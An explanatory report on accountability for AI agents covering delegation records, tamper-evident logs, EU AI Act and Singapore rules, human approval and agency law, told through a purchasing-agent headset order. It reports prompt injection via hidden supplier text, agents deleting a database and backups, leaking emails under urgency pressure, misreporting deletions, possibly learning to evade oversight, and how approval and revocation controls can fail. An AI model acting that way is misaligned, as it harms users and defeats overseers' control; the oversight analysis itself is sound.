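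Fisher and Galluzzo explain in their post for NIST how shared credentials undermine this kind of proof. If Dana gives the AI agent her password, the ordering system can't distinguish her from the software. They consider this especially serious for financial transactions and health information. Agents on a user's own computer cause a similar problem when they run under the user's account. They can execute commands that the user has neither understood nor agreed to, and the computer attributes those commands to the user.

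NIST's definitions cover false denials, but shared credentials also harm people whose denials are true. An employee who ordered 500 headsets can falsely blame the AI agent, and Dana, who didn't order them, has no record to prove it.

Companies might try to solve this by asking Dana to approve every step, but consent fatigue would make her approvals weaker evidence. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets an AI agent ask its user for more information during a task. An agent could use elicitation to request a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol's documentation advises against using it to request sensitive information.

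### What a delegation record proves

The fourth log entry, together with the authorization server's records, is strong evidence that Dana let the purchasing AI agent create orders, but much weaker evidence that she wanted this one. The permission `orders.create` allows an order for 500 headsets as well as one for 50, so this order was within the authority she granted even though it was contrary to what she meant.

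If the grant were more detailed, with Dana's limits written into the token, an auditor could compare the order with them. But if a language model wrote 500 instead of 50 when translating her request into those limits, and Dana approved it without noticing, the record would show that she consented to an order she never intended.

An auditor would therefore want Dana's original words and the exact text of the approval screen as well as the grant. If the screen displayed "Allow the purchasing agent to create orders?", her click is little evidence that she agreed to buy headsets. It would be stronger evidence if the screen had shown the quantity, the supplier and the total price. Her response time may also help. If she approved the request after one second, and it was her fortieth approval that morning, her click is poor evidence that she read the screen.

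### Records in several hands

Even if all this evidence exists, the employer may not hold it. The authorization server has Dana's approval, and the ordering system has the order. The company that hosts the AI agent may have her request and the list of tool calls, while the model's provider may have what the model received and returned. The supplier can change the page with the hidden text at any time, so the employer would have trouble proving what it contained on 8 December unless the AI agent had saved a copy.

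After the August 2026 ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity, a dispute over an AI shopping assistant, HaystackID, which sells services for collecting electronic evidence, described how records of what such an assistant did can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI company's systems. In US federal lawsuits, a party must produce documents within its "possession, custody, or control". A user who can export a chat history arguably controls it, but the other side may need the user's consent or a subpoena to get internal logs from the AI company's servers. US law also generally stops covered communications providers from giving the contents of stored messages to private litigants.

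An AI company may also delete logs before anyone can audit them. A user who expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve evidence, but a company outside the lawsuit generally has no such duty until it receives a subpoena or court order, so its scheduled deletions can continue. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, but OpenAI was a defendant in that case, a copyright suit brought by The New York Times. HaystackID has an interest in making evidence sound difficult to collect, but it is right that if a company agrees that its AI provider will retain nothing, there will be nothing to recover later.

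The records must also survive attempts to alter them. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident logs without prescribing a method. A common one is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a function that turns any text into a short string, or fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text changes the fingerprint. If someone changes 500 to 50 in the third entry, h₃ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor. An auditor can't tell from the chain whether an entry was false when the system wrote it, or whether the system failed to record an event.

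The AI agent should have no permission to edit or delete the log, or it could destroy the evidence much as the PocketOS agent destroyed the backups.

Full records reduce privacy because they include copies of any customer records, private messages and confidential budgets the model reads, often with more detail about employees than an ordinary log contains. Investigators need this text to examine a model's choice, but a privacy officer would want to delete it. One compromise is to keep the text in a separate store that few authorised people can read, and put only a cryptographic hash of it in the main log. An auditor can then use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the text, but only until the company deletes it.

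### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. An AI agent that buys office equipment would probably not be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could be. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

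Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for certain biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't require the log to name the person for whom an AI agent acted, or to distinguish the agent from its user. A provider of one of these systems could therefore follow either the workload or the delegated-actor approach.

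Two further articles set how long companies must keep the logs. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the system's provider to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for the deployer that uses the system. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so neither guarantees that a provider or deployer can obtain a separate model company's records.

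These duties don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two starting dates for all three articles:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems connected with products covered by the EU laws in Annex I.

The rules generally apply to systems on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer that starts using an AI agent for recruitment in 2026 might therefore never have to keep logs under these articles if the agent's design never changes significantly.

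The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies to retain data and documents for the systems it supervises. These include many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Such an order could extend retention beyond the six-month minimum, but it would serve the regulator's own supervision. An employer disputing an invoice would still need another way to obtain the records.

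## How do regulators define AI agents, and who must oversee them?

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. Dana's employer would have the same position under the Act whether it recorded its purchasing agent as a workload, a delegated actor or part of Dana's own session. The agent would be an AI system, with a provider that supplies it and a deployer that uses it. Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents, but that guidance also places responsibility on the organisations and people around the software.

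### The EU's two existing definitions

The European Commission acknowledges in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its AI Act help desk, that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that it has no legal definition. It considers the Act's existing definitions of an AI system, in Article 3(1), and a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), sufficient. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An AI agent typically contains such a model and usually has some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system.

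Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that AI agents meet every part of Article 3(1), and discuss three of its phrases in detail:

- "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that never asks.
- "Adaptiveness after deployment" covers an agent that accumulates memories or changes its approach after feedback.
- Influence on "physical or virtual environments" covers an agent that uses tools to change something outside itself, such as a supplier's order book.

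An AI agent can therefore involve both a regulated model and a regulated system. Suppose a software vendor sells the purchasing AI agent and pays an AI company for the language model inside it. The AI company has duties for the model, the vendor is the provider of the system, and Dana's employer is the deployer. If the employer built the agent itself, it could be both provider and deployer. The AI company has extra risk-management duties if officials designate its model as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation.

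This approach treats the AI agent as a product. Nannini and colleagues write that how an agent is regulated depends on its field, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices mainly raises data protection questions unless it also judges creditworthiness. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than with its architecture. Classing the agent as a workload or a delegated actor would not change the employer's duties under the Act, although good identity records would help with the inventory.

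The July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for organisations that want to assess high-risk systems. The relevant code covers emerging technologies that the other codes leave out. It helps determine which assessors may examine an AI agent, but it creates no separate duties for the agent's provider or deployer.

### Does the definition cover actions?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the existing definition might not capture AI agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, had offered only "preliminary observations".

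The wording of Article 3(1) gives the objection some support, because it lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, but not actions. In an AI agent, the language model produces text, and separate code carries out actions such as placing an order or deleting a database. Someone could argue that the Act covers the text but not what the code does with it.

The Commission's reading is still stronger. The list of outputs begins with "such as", so it is not complete, and the definition applies to the whole system, including the code that calls the tools. A provider would struggle to explain why software that recommends an order stops being an AI system when it also places the order.

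The objection is stronger against the rules that follow from the definition. Nannini and colleagues cite earlier legal research that found strain in the Act's assumptions of separate technical products, stable risks and fixed roles. The purchasing AI agent might use a tool next month that its provider did not know about when it sold the agent. The European Commission still calls its considerations preliminary, and says only that its AI Office will consider developing strategies for the risks of AI agents if needed.

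### When is an AI agent high-risk?

The Act's human oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III, such as employment.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is a problem for companies that sell an AI agent for any kind of office work. If a provider presents its agent as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk, especially where such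 uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows the agent sorting job applications.

A deployer can also take on the provider's obligations. Suppose the vendor sells its agent only for purchasing, and Dana's employer starts using it to rank job applicants. The employer has changed the system's intended purpose and made it high-risk, so it may now have to meet a provider's obligations.

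A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several AI agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and this extends to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent reads applications, a second scores them and a third writes the shortlist, the three form one high-risk system. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes a limited exception for genuinely separable components that do only procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

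Identity engineers want each sub-agent to have its own identifier and narrow permissions, so the three recruitment agents would count as three security principals but one regulated system. The company needs separate identities to limit and trace each agent, and it also needs a single assessment of what they do together.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation's extended deadline was 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

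### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, including the log retention described earlier. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. As Arthur Cox explains, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area of use. Since high-risk systems must have human oversight, a provider cannot use that oversight as a reason for exemption.

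Nannini and colleagues identify two difficulties in applying Article 14 to AI agents. Agents take intermediate steps without approval, a gap that any technical standard for the article would have to address. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, may also teach an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

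European standards bodies are drafting a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The Future Society, a policy organisation that Nannini and colleagues quote, says the standards will "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties but left several others in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which includes Articles 14 and 26.

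| Duty | AI agents it affects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | All | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support AI literacy among staff, in the amended form | All | 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency | Those that interact with people or generate content | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight and deployer duties, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
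| Human oversight and deployer duties, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems connected with products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The AI literacy duty affects overseers most directly today. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that the people who operate AI systems for them knew enough about AI. According to White & Case, they now have to take measures to help those people develop that knowledge. Dana's employer should therefore offer some training to the people who use its purchasing agent.

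Different authorities may supervise the provider and the deployer. Under the amendment on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It supervises a deployer of such a system only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group of companies. If Dana's employer bought its purchasing agent directly from the company that made the model, the AI Office would supervise the seller and a national authority would supervise the employer, so an investigation into one order could involve both authorities.

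### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the country's guidance on AI agents at Davos in January 2026, in a statement titled *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It makes recommendations and carries no legal penalties.

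IMDA accepts that there is no consensus definition of AI agents. It says they usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to reach a goal a user has set. It also calls them "software systems built on LLMs" (large language models) and traces many of their risks to ordinary software and to LLMs.

It separates two properties that the word "autonomous" tends to combine. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how freely it can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and human involvement. A purchasing agent that can pay any supplier has a large action-space even if it must follow a fixed procedure, while one that can only read catalogues has a small action-space even if nobody supervises it.

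IMDA borrows some of its controls from staff management. It wants organisations to extend identity management from people to AI agents, giving each agent a unique identity and recording whether it acts independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do, and the agents do not take on the responsibility an employee would have.

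In the US, Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST advise giving AI agents their own identities and permissions, which makes the agents resemble staff in that respect. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly describes agentic AI as acting with limited human interaction and pursuing goals instead of isolated tasks, according to Nannini and colleagues.

| Source | Description of an AI agent | Status | How it treats the AI agent | Who is responsible for oversight |
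|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, on the EU AI Act | An AI system, typically containing a general-purpose model | Binding law, with a preliminary reading of how it applies | As a product | The provider and deployer, with formal human oversight if the system is high-risk |
| IMDA | Software built on a language model that plans and acts over several steps towards a user's goal | Guidance | As a tool of the organisation, with identity controls like those for staff | The deploying organisation, through named roles |
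| NIST | Software that decides and acts with limited human supervision | Advice | As a separate entity in the company's identity system | The user or organisation operating it, through identity and access controls |

None of these descriptions makes the AI agent responsible for itself. They differ mainly in how much the people in charge are expected to do. The EU imposes enforceable duties that depend mostly on the system's purpose, while IMDA gives much more detailed advice about daily supervision.

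### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA describes four ways for a person and an AI agent to divide the work. They could apply to Dana's purchase as follows:

| Arrangement | The person's role | The headset purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Dana approves each search and the order |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | Dana approves the order and can stop the search |
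| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | Dana approves only an order above 3,000 euros |
| Agent operates, human observes | May audit the work afterwards | Finance finds the 30,000 euro invoice in January |

Any of the first three arrangements could have stopped the order for 500 headsets if Dana saw the quantity and had time to read it. The fourth would have revealed the mistake only after the supplier could claim payment.

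IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as trying to reach a system outside the agent's normal work. Users may set extra limits. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can ask the reviewer to write a reason before approving or rejecting.

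X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. It also trains them to spot cases its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths. In the EU, these human checks could help X0PA's customers oversee the system, but it would still be classified as high-risk under the draft guidelines.

### Six hundred approvals a day

Approval takes time, and the amount grows with each new AI agent. Suppose one employee supervises 20 agents, each agent asks for approval 30 times a day, and each decision takes 20 seconds:

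20 agents × 30 requests × 20 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

That is nearly half a working day, before allowing for interruptions or difficult cases. An employee with only half an hour would have three seconds for each of the 600 requests, which is enough to press "approve" but hardly enough to check the supplier, quantity and total.

This will likely lead to consent fatigue, which Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST warn about. They say reflexive approval undermines the accountability it was meant to provide. But their evidence is an analogy with repeated login prompts, and they give no figures for how often people approve an AI agent's requests without scrutiny.

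Other evidence is also thin. Invariant Labs said that many Claude Desktop users choose "Always Allow" but gave no count. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user overreached less often, but the user was simulated and never got tired. The warning about fatigue is plausible and fits what happens with login requests, but these sources don't show how many requests users can review before their attention fails.

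IMDA suggests that organisations measure for themselves whether human oversight is working. Reviewers may be rubber-stamping an agent's actions if they rarely reject or change them (a low override rate) or if they respond very quickly. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

If a reviewer rejects only three of 600 requests, the agents may be making few mistakes, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the requests. A company could test this by occasionally planting requests that a careful person would refuse, such as an order for ten times the requested quantity. If the reviewer stops only four of ten planted requests, the approval step is probably missing many real errors too.

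### Asking less often

A company can reduce the amount of human review by sorting actions by risk. In another of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how harmful a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. An AI agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

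With the same proportions, the employee's 600 requests would shrink to 180 approvals, or one hour at 20 seconds each. But sorting by risk removes the easy decisions first, so the remaining 180 would be harder than average. At Dayos, the engineer reads a diagnosis and a proposed fix, which could easily take two minutes, and 180 of those decisions would take six hours. Dayos also still asks the person who made a low-risk request to confirm the solution, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The case study reports the money Dayos saved on software licences but no error rates.

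Standing permission is another way to save time. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs no approval to read files. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval for a type of command can be permanent within a project. But an attacker may find a harmful use for a command the developer has already approved. CodeBuddy therefore checks for suspicious versions of approved commands and can ask for approval again, for example when a command that normally downloads documentation also writes an unexpected file.

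CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in ordinary language before it asks for approval, which helps developers who cannot read the commands themselves. But if the model that writes the explanation has also read an attacker's text, the explanation could be wrong in the attacker's favour. The exact command, or the quantity and price in Dana's case, should come from the system that will carry it out.

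Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST mention "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions together. Dana could approve a plan to compare four suppliers and buy up to 50 headsets for up to 3,000 euros. If each agent's 30 daily requests belonged to three tasks, the employee would review 60 plans instead of 600 requests. At two minutes per plan, that would take two hours. The method works only if another system blocks actions outside the plan. Otherwise, the agent could show Dana a sensible plan and then follow the hidden text.

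### Approval through an authorization server

When an AI agent asks for approval in its own chat window, it also reports the answer, so a compromised agent could falsely report that the user agreed. Kasselman and colleagues instead require the authorization server to issue a grant, which other systems can verify.

They suggest a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, which contacts the user through a separate channel. For an order above the agent's normal limit, it could work like this:

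1. The purchasing AI agent asks the authorization server for permission to place the order.
2. The server decides that the request needs Dana's explicit confirmation.
3. Dana receives a notification in an authenticator app on her phone.
4. She approves or rejects the request there, so the agent never handles her login details.
5. If she approves, the server issues the authority and the agent can present it to the ordering system.

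This gives an auditor better evidence than a chat message, because the agent cannot create Dana's approval by itself. Like any approval screen, the notification still has to show the quantity and price.

CIBA does not reduce the number of decisions. It may also use the same kind of phone notification as the login attacks NIST describes, so a company should save it for actions that deserve an interruption. Kasselman and colleagues add that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task, because the protocol covers only requests that the client starts. They expect this may need further design work.

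Dana may be asleep or on holiday when the agent needs approval. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the supervisor can't be reached or no approval policy covers it. The headsets might arrive late, but the agent would not act without approval. A company that finds this too disruptive can appoint a second approver.

### Revocation

An overseer also needs a way to withdraw authority. The company might cancel Dana's grant for this purchase, which should leave the agent free to reorder printer paper on Monday. It might instead suspend the agent's own identity, which would stop both the purchase and the paper order. If the agent impersonates Dana, the company's options are worse, because blocking her session to stop the agent also blocks her.

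How quickly access can be revoked depends on how receiving systems check access tokens. A system that validates signed tokens locally may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Checking each token with the authorization server means the system can reject a revoked token immediately, but every request then depends on an extra call to that server.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a way to warn systems that have already accepted a token. The authorization server or another service can signal that someone has ended a session, disabled a user or found a new risk. Systems that receive the signal must stop relying on old tokens and decisions "without undue delay". But subscribing to these signals is optional, and the draft sets no specific deadline. An outside supplier that does not subscribe could keep accepting an unexpired token.

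Even immediate revocation only prevents further actions. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, less time than most people would need to read an alert and find the right button. Revocation also cannot undo an order that a supplier has accepted. Irreversible actions therefore need automatic limits and prior approval, while revocation is more useful against an agent that keeps making smaller mistakes.

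### A named owner

Someone has to receive the alerts, watch the approval figures and decide when to suspend the agent. IMDA recommends tying each AI agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent helps engineers trace which agent started another, but the chain must eventually lead to a person. Tying it to a department can also leave the agent without a human overseer if nobody there knows that the agent is theirs.

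In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an AI system that drafts reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and the people who use a draft check it before relying on it. For the purchasing AI agent, the head of procurement might own the use case while Dana remains responsible for checking her order.

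Naming that person does not transfer the employer's duties as a deployer under the EU AI Act, and it does little good if the owner has no real control. When an outside vendor runs the agent, IMDA advises the customer to set out each side's obligations in the contract and to ask for separate identity tokens for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the vendor refuses, the customer can limit what the agent can access or choose another product. The head of procurement needs the authority to make that choice and a way to suspend the agent without waiting for the vendor's help desk.

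## Can software be an agent in the legal sense?

Under the US common law of agency, Dana's purchasing AI agent is not a legal agent, even if the company's systems accurately record that it acts for her. A legal agent must be a person, and current law treats software as something a person uses. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls this the apparent consensus, although some scholars have disputed it since the 1990s. Scholars disagree more about whether agency law can still help govern AI agents and whether lawmakers should make them legal persons.

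Most of the debate starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. US courts and legislatures widely rely on it, although it is not a statute. Dana's employer pays in euros, so another country's law would probably govern its order. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that legal proposals for AI agents rely heavily on the common law and leave out civil law and other systems.

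### What makes someone a legal agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent must put the principal's interests first. The principal must show assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent. The relationship doesn't require a contract.

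Suppose Dana's employer asks Ben, a human buyer, to order 50 headsets for up to 3,000 euros. If Ben agrees and the employer can change his instructions at any time, he is a legal agent. The employer can hold him to his duties, and the supplier can hold him responsible for his own wrongs, such as fraud. If he stays within his authority, his order also binds the employer and the supplier to each other.

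When software replaces Ben as the agent, the only relationship left between legal persons is the one between the employer and the supplier. Nobody can sue the software for ignoring its instructions or collect money from it. The personhood requirement therefore matters in practice, because much of agency law consists of claims against the agent.

### Computer programs under section 1.04

Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government, or an organisation or other entity, such as a corporation, that has the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that comment e to the section excludes "instrumentalities", such as animals and objects, which people can use to change their own legal position.

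The comment puts software in this excluded group, describing it as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" under the common law. It adds that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

The words "at present" allow for change. Kolt points out that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier opposing scholarship. According to Powell, that article described programs that only follow their internal programming, whereas autonomous systems can respond to events their designers didn't foresee. Powell would recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law.

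Powell is right that this description of software fits a language-model agent badly. But autonomy alone doesn't seem to satisfy section 1.04, which depends on the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. The notes to the section discuss dogs, which have their own desires and purposes but are not persons. A corporation has no mind, yet it is a person because the law gave it that status. A more capable model might give lawmakers a reason to change the rule, but its capability alone would not satisfy the current one.

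### Assent and control

If a court ignored the personhood requirement, the purchasing AI agent would meet some of the other elements of agency and fail others.

The employer shows its assent by installing the AI agent and letting staff use it. The AI agent might appear to assent by replying, "I'll order 50 headsets." A court would not have to find a mental state behind those words. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that whether an agency relationship exists depends on how a reasonable person would judge the situation. But unlike Ben's "I'll do it," the software's reply does not commit it to any duties that a court can enforce.

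The employer has partial control because it can instruct the AI agent, restrict its tools and switch it off. The AI agent's unpredictability does not rule out agency, because under another comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

The larger problem is that the employer shares control over what the AI agent does. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, lists others who shape its behavior: the model's trainer, the company that hosts the model, the developer of the surrounding software and the user who writes the prompt. Agency law can handle intermediaries and several principals, but it treats each link as a relationship between a principal and an agent, and most of these companies never agreed to be either.

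### Actual and apparent authority

A legal agent has actual authority to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. This includes implied authority to fill in missing details. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document overnight for up to 100 dollars. The agent may choose the courier, but an agent who spends 150 dollars without authority owes the principal the extra 50.

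On the same reasoning, the purchasing AI agent could choose a supplier and a delivery date, but it would have no actual authority to buy 500 headsets, because Dana asked for 50. The hidden text on a supplier's page doesn't change this, since a third party cannot expand the authority that a principal has given. Agency law is therefore clear on prompt injection, although the language model may be unable to apply the rule.

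Legal authority can also differ from technical permission. If Dana's access token allowed `orders.create` and set no limit on the amount, the company's systems allowed the AI agent to place an order that it would have lacked legal authority to place.

Apparent authority protects third parties. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The Restatement defines it as a power held by "an agent or other actor", so the rule reaches beyond true legal agents. Someone could argue that "other actor" includes software, but comment e treats programs as tools, which suggests that it does not.

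If the rule did apply, the supplier would have a good case where the employer had registered the purchasing AI agent with the supplier and paid the agent's bills for a year. An order ten times the usual size would weaken that case. The supplier could hardly claim a reasonable belief if it had planted the hidden text itself. An innocent supplier whose website a criminal had altered might succeed.

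Technical records could make a legal difference here. If the AI agent shows the supplier a signed grant with a limit of 3,000 euros, the supplier has little reason to believe the agent may spend 30,000. If the limit exists only in Dana's chat window, the supplier cannot know about it. When the employer withdraws the grant, actual authority ends, but apparent authority lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent is still authorized. A revocation signal that reaches the supplier would therefore do more to end apparent authority than one that stays inside the employer's network.

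### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) considers this for services that carry out transactions on a customer's behalf. Even if the provider exceeded its authority, a court might ask whether the customer later ratified the act.

Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. If the employer's payment software paid the 30,000 euro invoice before anyone read it, the payment would be weak evidence of approval. The evidence would be much stronger if finance noticed the quantity in January and the company then handed out all 500 headsets.

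Treating the AI agent as a tool also complicates ratification, because ratifying means adopting what another actor did in one's name, and a tool is not an actor. A court might instead treat keeping the headsets as the company's own acceptance of them, and would probably reach a similar result.

### Loyalty, care and obedience

Once an agency relationship exists, the agent owes duties to the principal. They would apply to Ben and the purchasing AI agent as follows:

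| Duty | Ben | The purchasing AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (section 8.01) | May not take a supplier's commission unless his employer gives informed consent | Wants no commission, but its developer may have built in a preference for suppliers that pay |
| Care (section 8.08) | Must be as careful and competent as buyers normally are | Has no accepted standard of a careful AI agent to meet |
| Obedience (section 8.09) | Must stay within 3,000 euros and follow lawful instructions | May treat the limit as one piece of text among many |
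| Disclosure (section 8.11) | Must pass on facts that his employer would want, such as a cheaper offer | May report something false without any means of checking it |

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fulfil any of the four duties. On loyalty, they cite a study in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On disclosure, they describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they remained in the text of the current session. Users pay for the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model processes. Another study found that the number of tokens could vary thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task, so an AI agent cannot reliably tell its user what a job will cost.

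Failures of care can be extreme. One AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, to someone who was not its owner but said the request was urgent.

These cases show that AI agents often fall short of the duties, but not that they could never meet them. Human agents also breach their duties, which is why courts have rules about breach. The argument is stronger on what happens after a breach. An employer can sue Ben, and his fear of that makes him more careful. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it.

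### Functional delegation and legal status

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* writes "agent" for the software and "Agent" for the legal role. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference draft with much of the same text, uses the same convention and warns against confusing functional delegation with legal status. Dana can delegate a task to software in the ordinary sense without creating a legal relationship with it. A user who misses the difference may expect loyalty that nobody has promised.

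One of Cheong's co-authors is Tobin South, whose paper for the OpenID Foundation urged companies to record explicit delegation to AI agents. The two positions are compatible, because a token that identifies the purchasing AI agent as Dana's delegate is a useful record of who allowed what but doesn't make the agent a party that owes her anything.

The legal agent may instead be the person or company using the software. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines LitAI, a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books. LitAI would be the author's legal agent, as a company that can owe duties and pay damages. By contrast, a traveller who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is the third party, because the software acts for the airline. The draft also considers treating the AI agent as LitAI's subagent, a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the job, but rejects this because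 a subagent must be answerable to the principal.

Under current law, the most straightforward reading of the headset order is that the employer is the principal, Dana is its legal agent and the purchasing AI agent is her tool. Dana's authority stops at 5,000 euros, so she wouldn't have had actual authority to place this order herself either. If an outside vendor ran the buying service and agreed to act on the employer's behalf and under its control, the vendor might also be a legal agent. A vendor that only licenses software probably hasn't agreed to that. When the AI agent reorders paper on Monday without a request, no employee places the order, and the natural reading is that the company is using its own equipment.

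### Would agent status protect the supplier?

An older article in Communications of the ACM argues that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would protect the people who use or deal with them, because courts could draw on a large body of settled law. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, adds that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions.

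The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes on this point, warns that agency law becomes unhelpful where AI systems are most autonomous, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that principals trying to escape liability typically argue either that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

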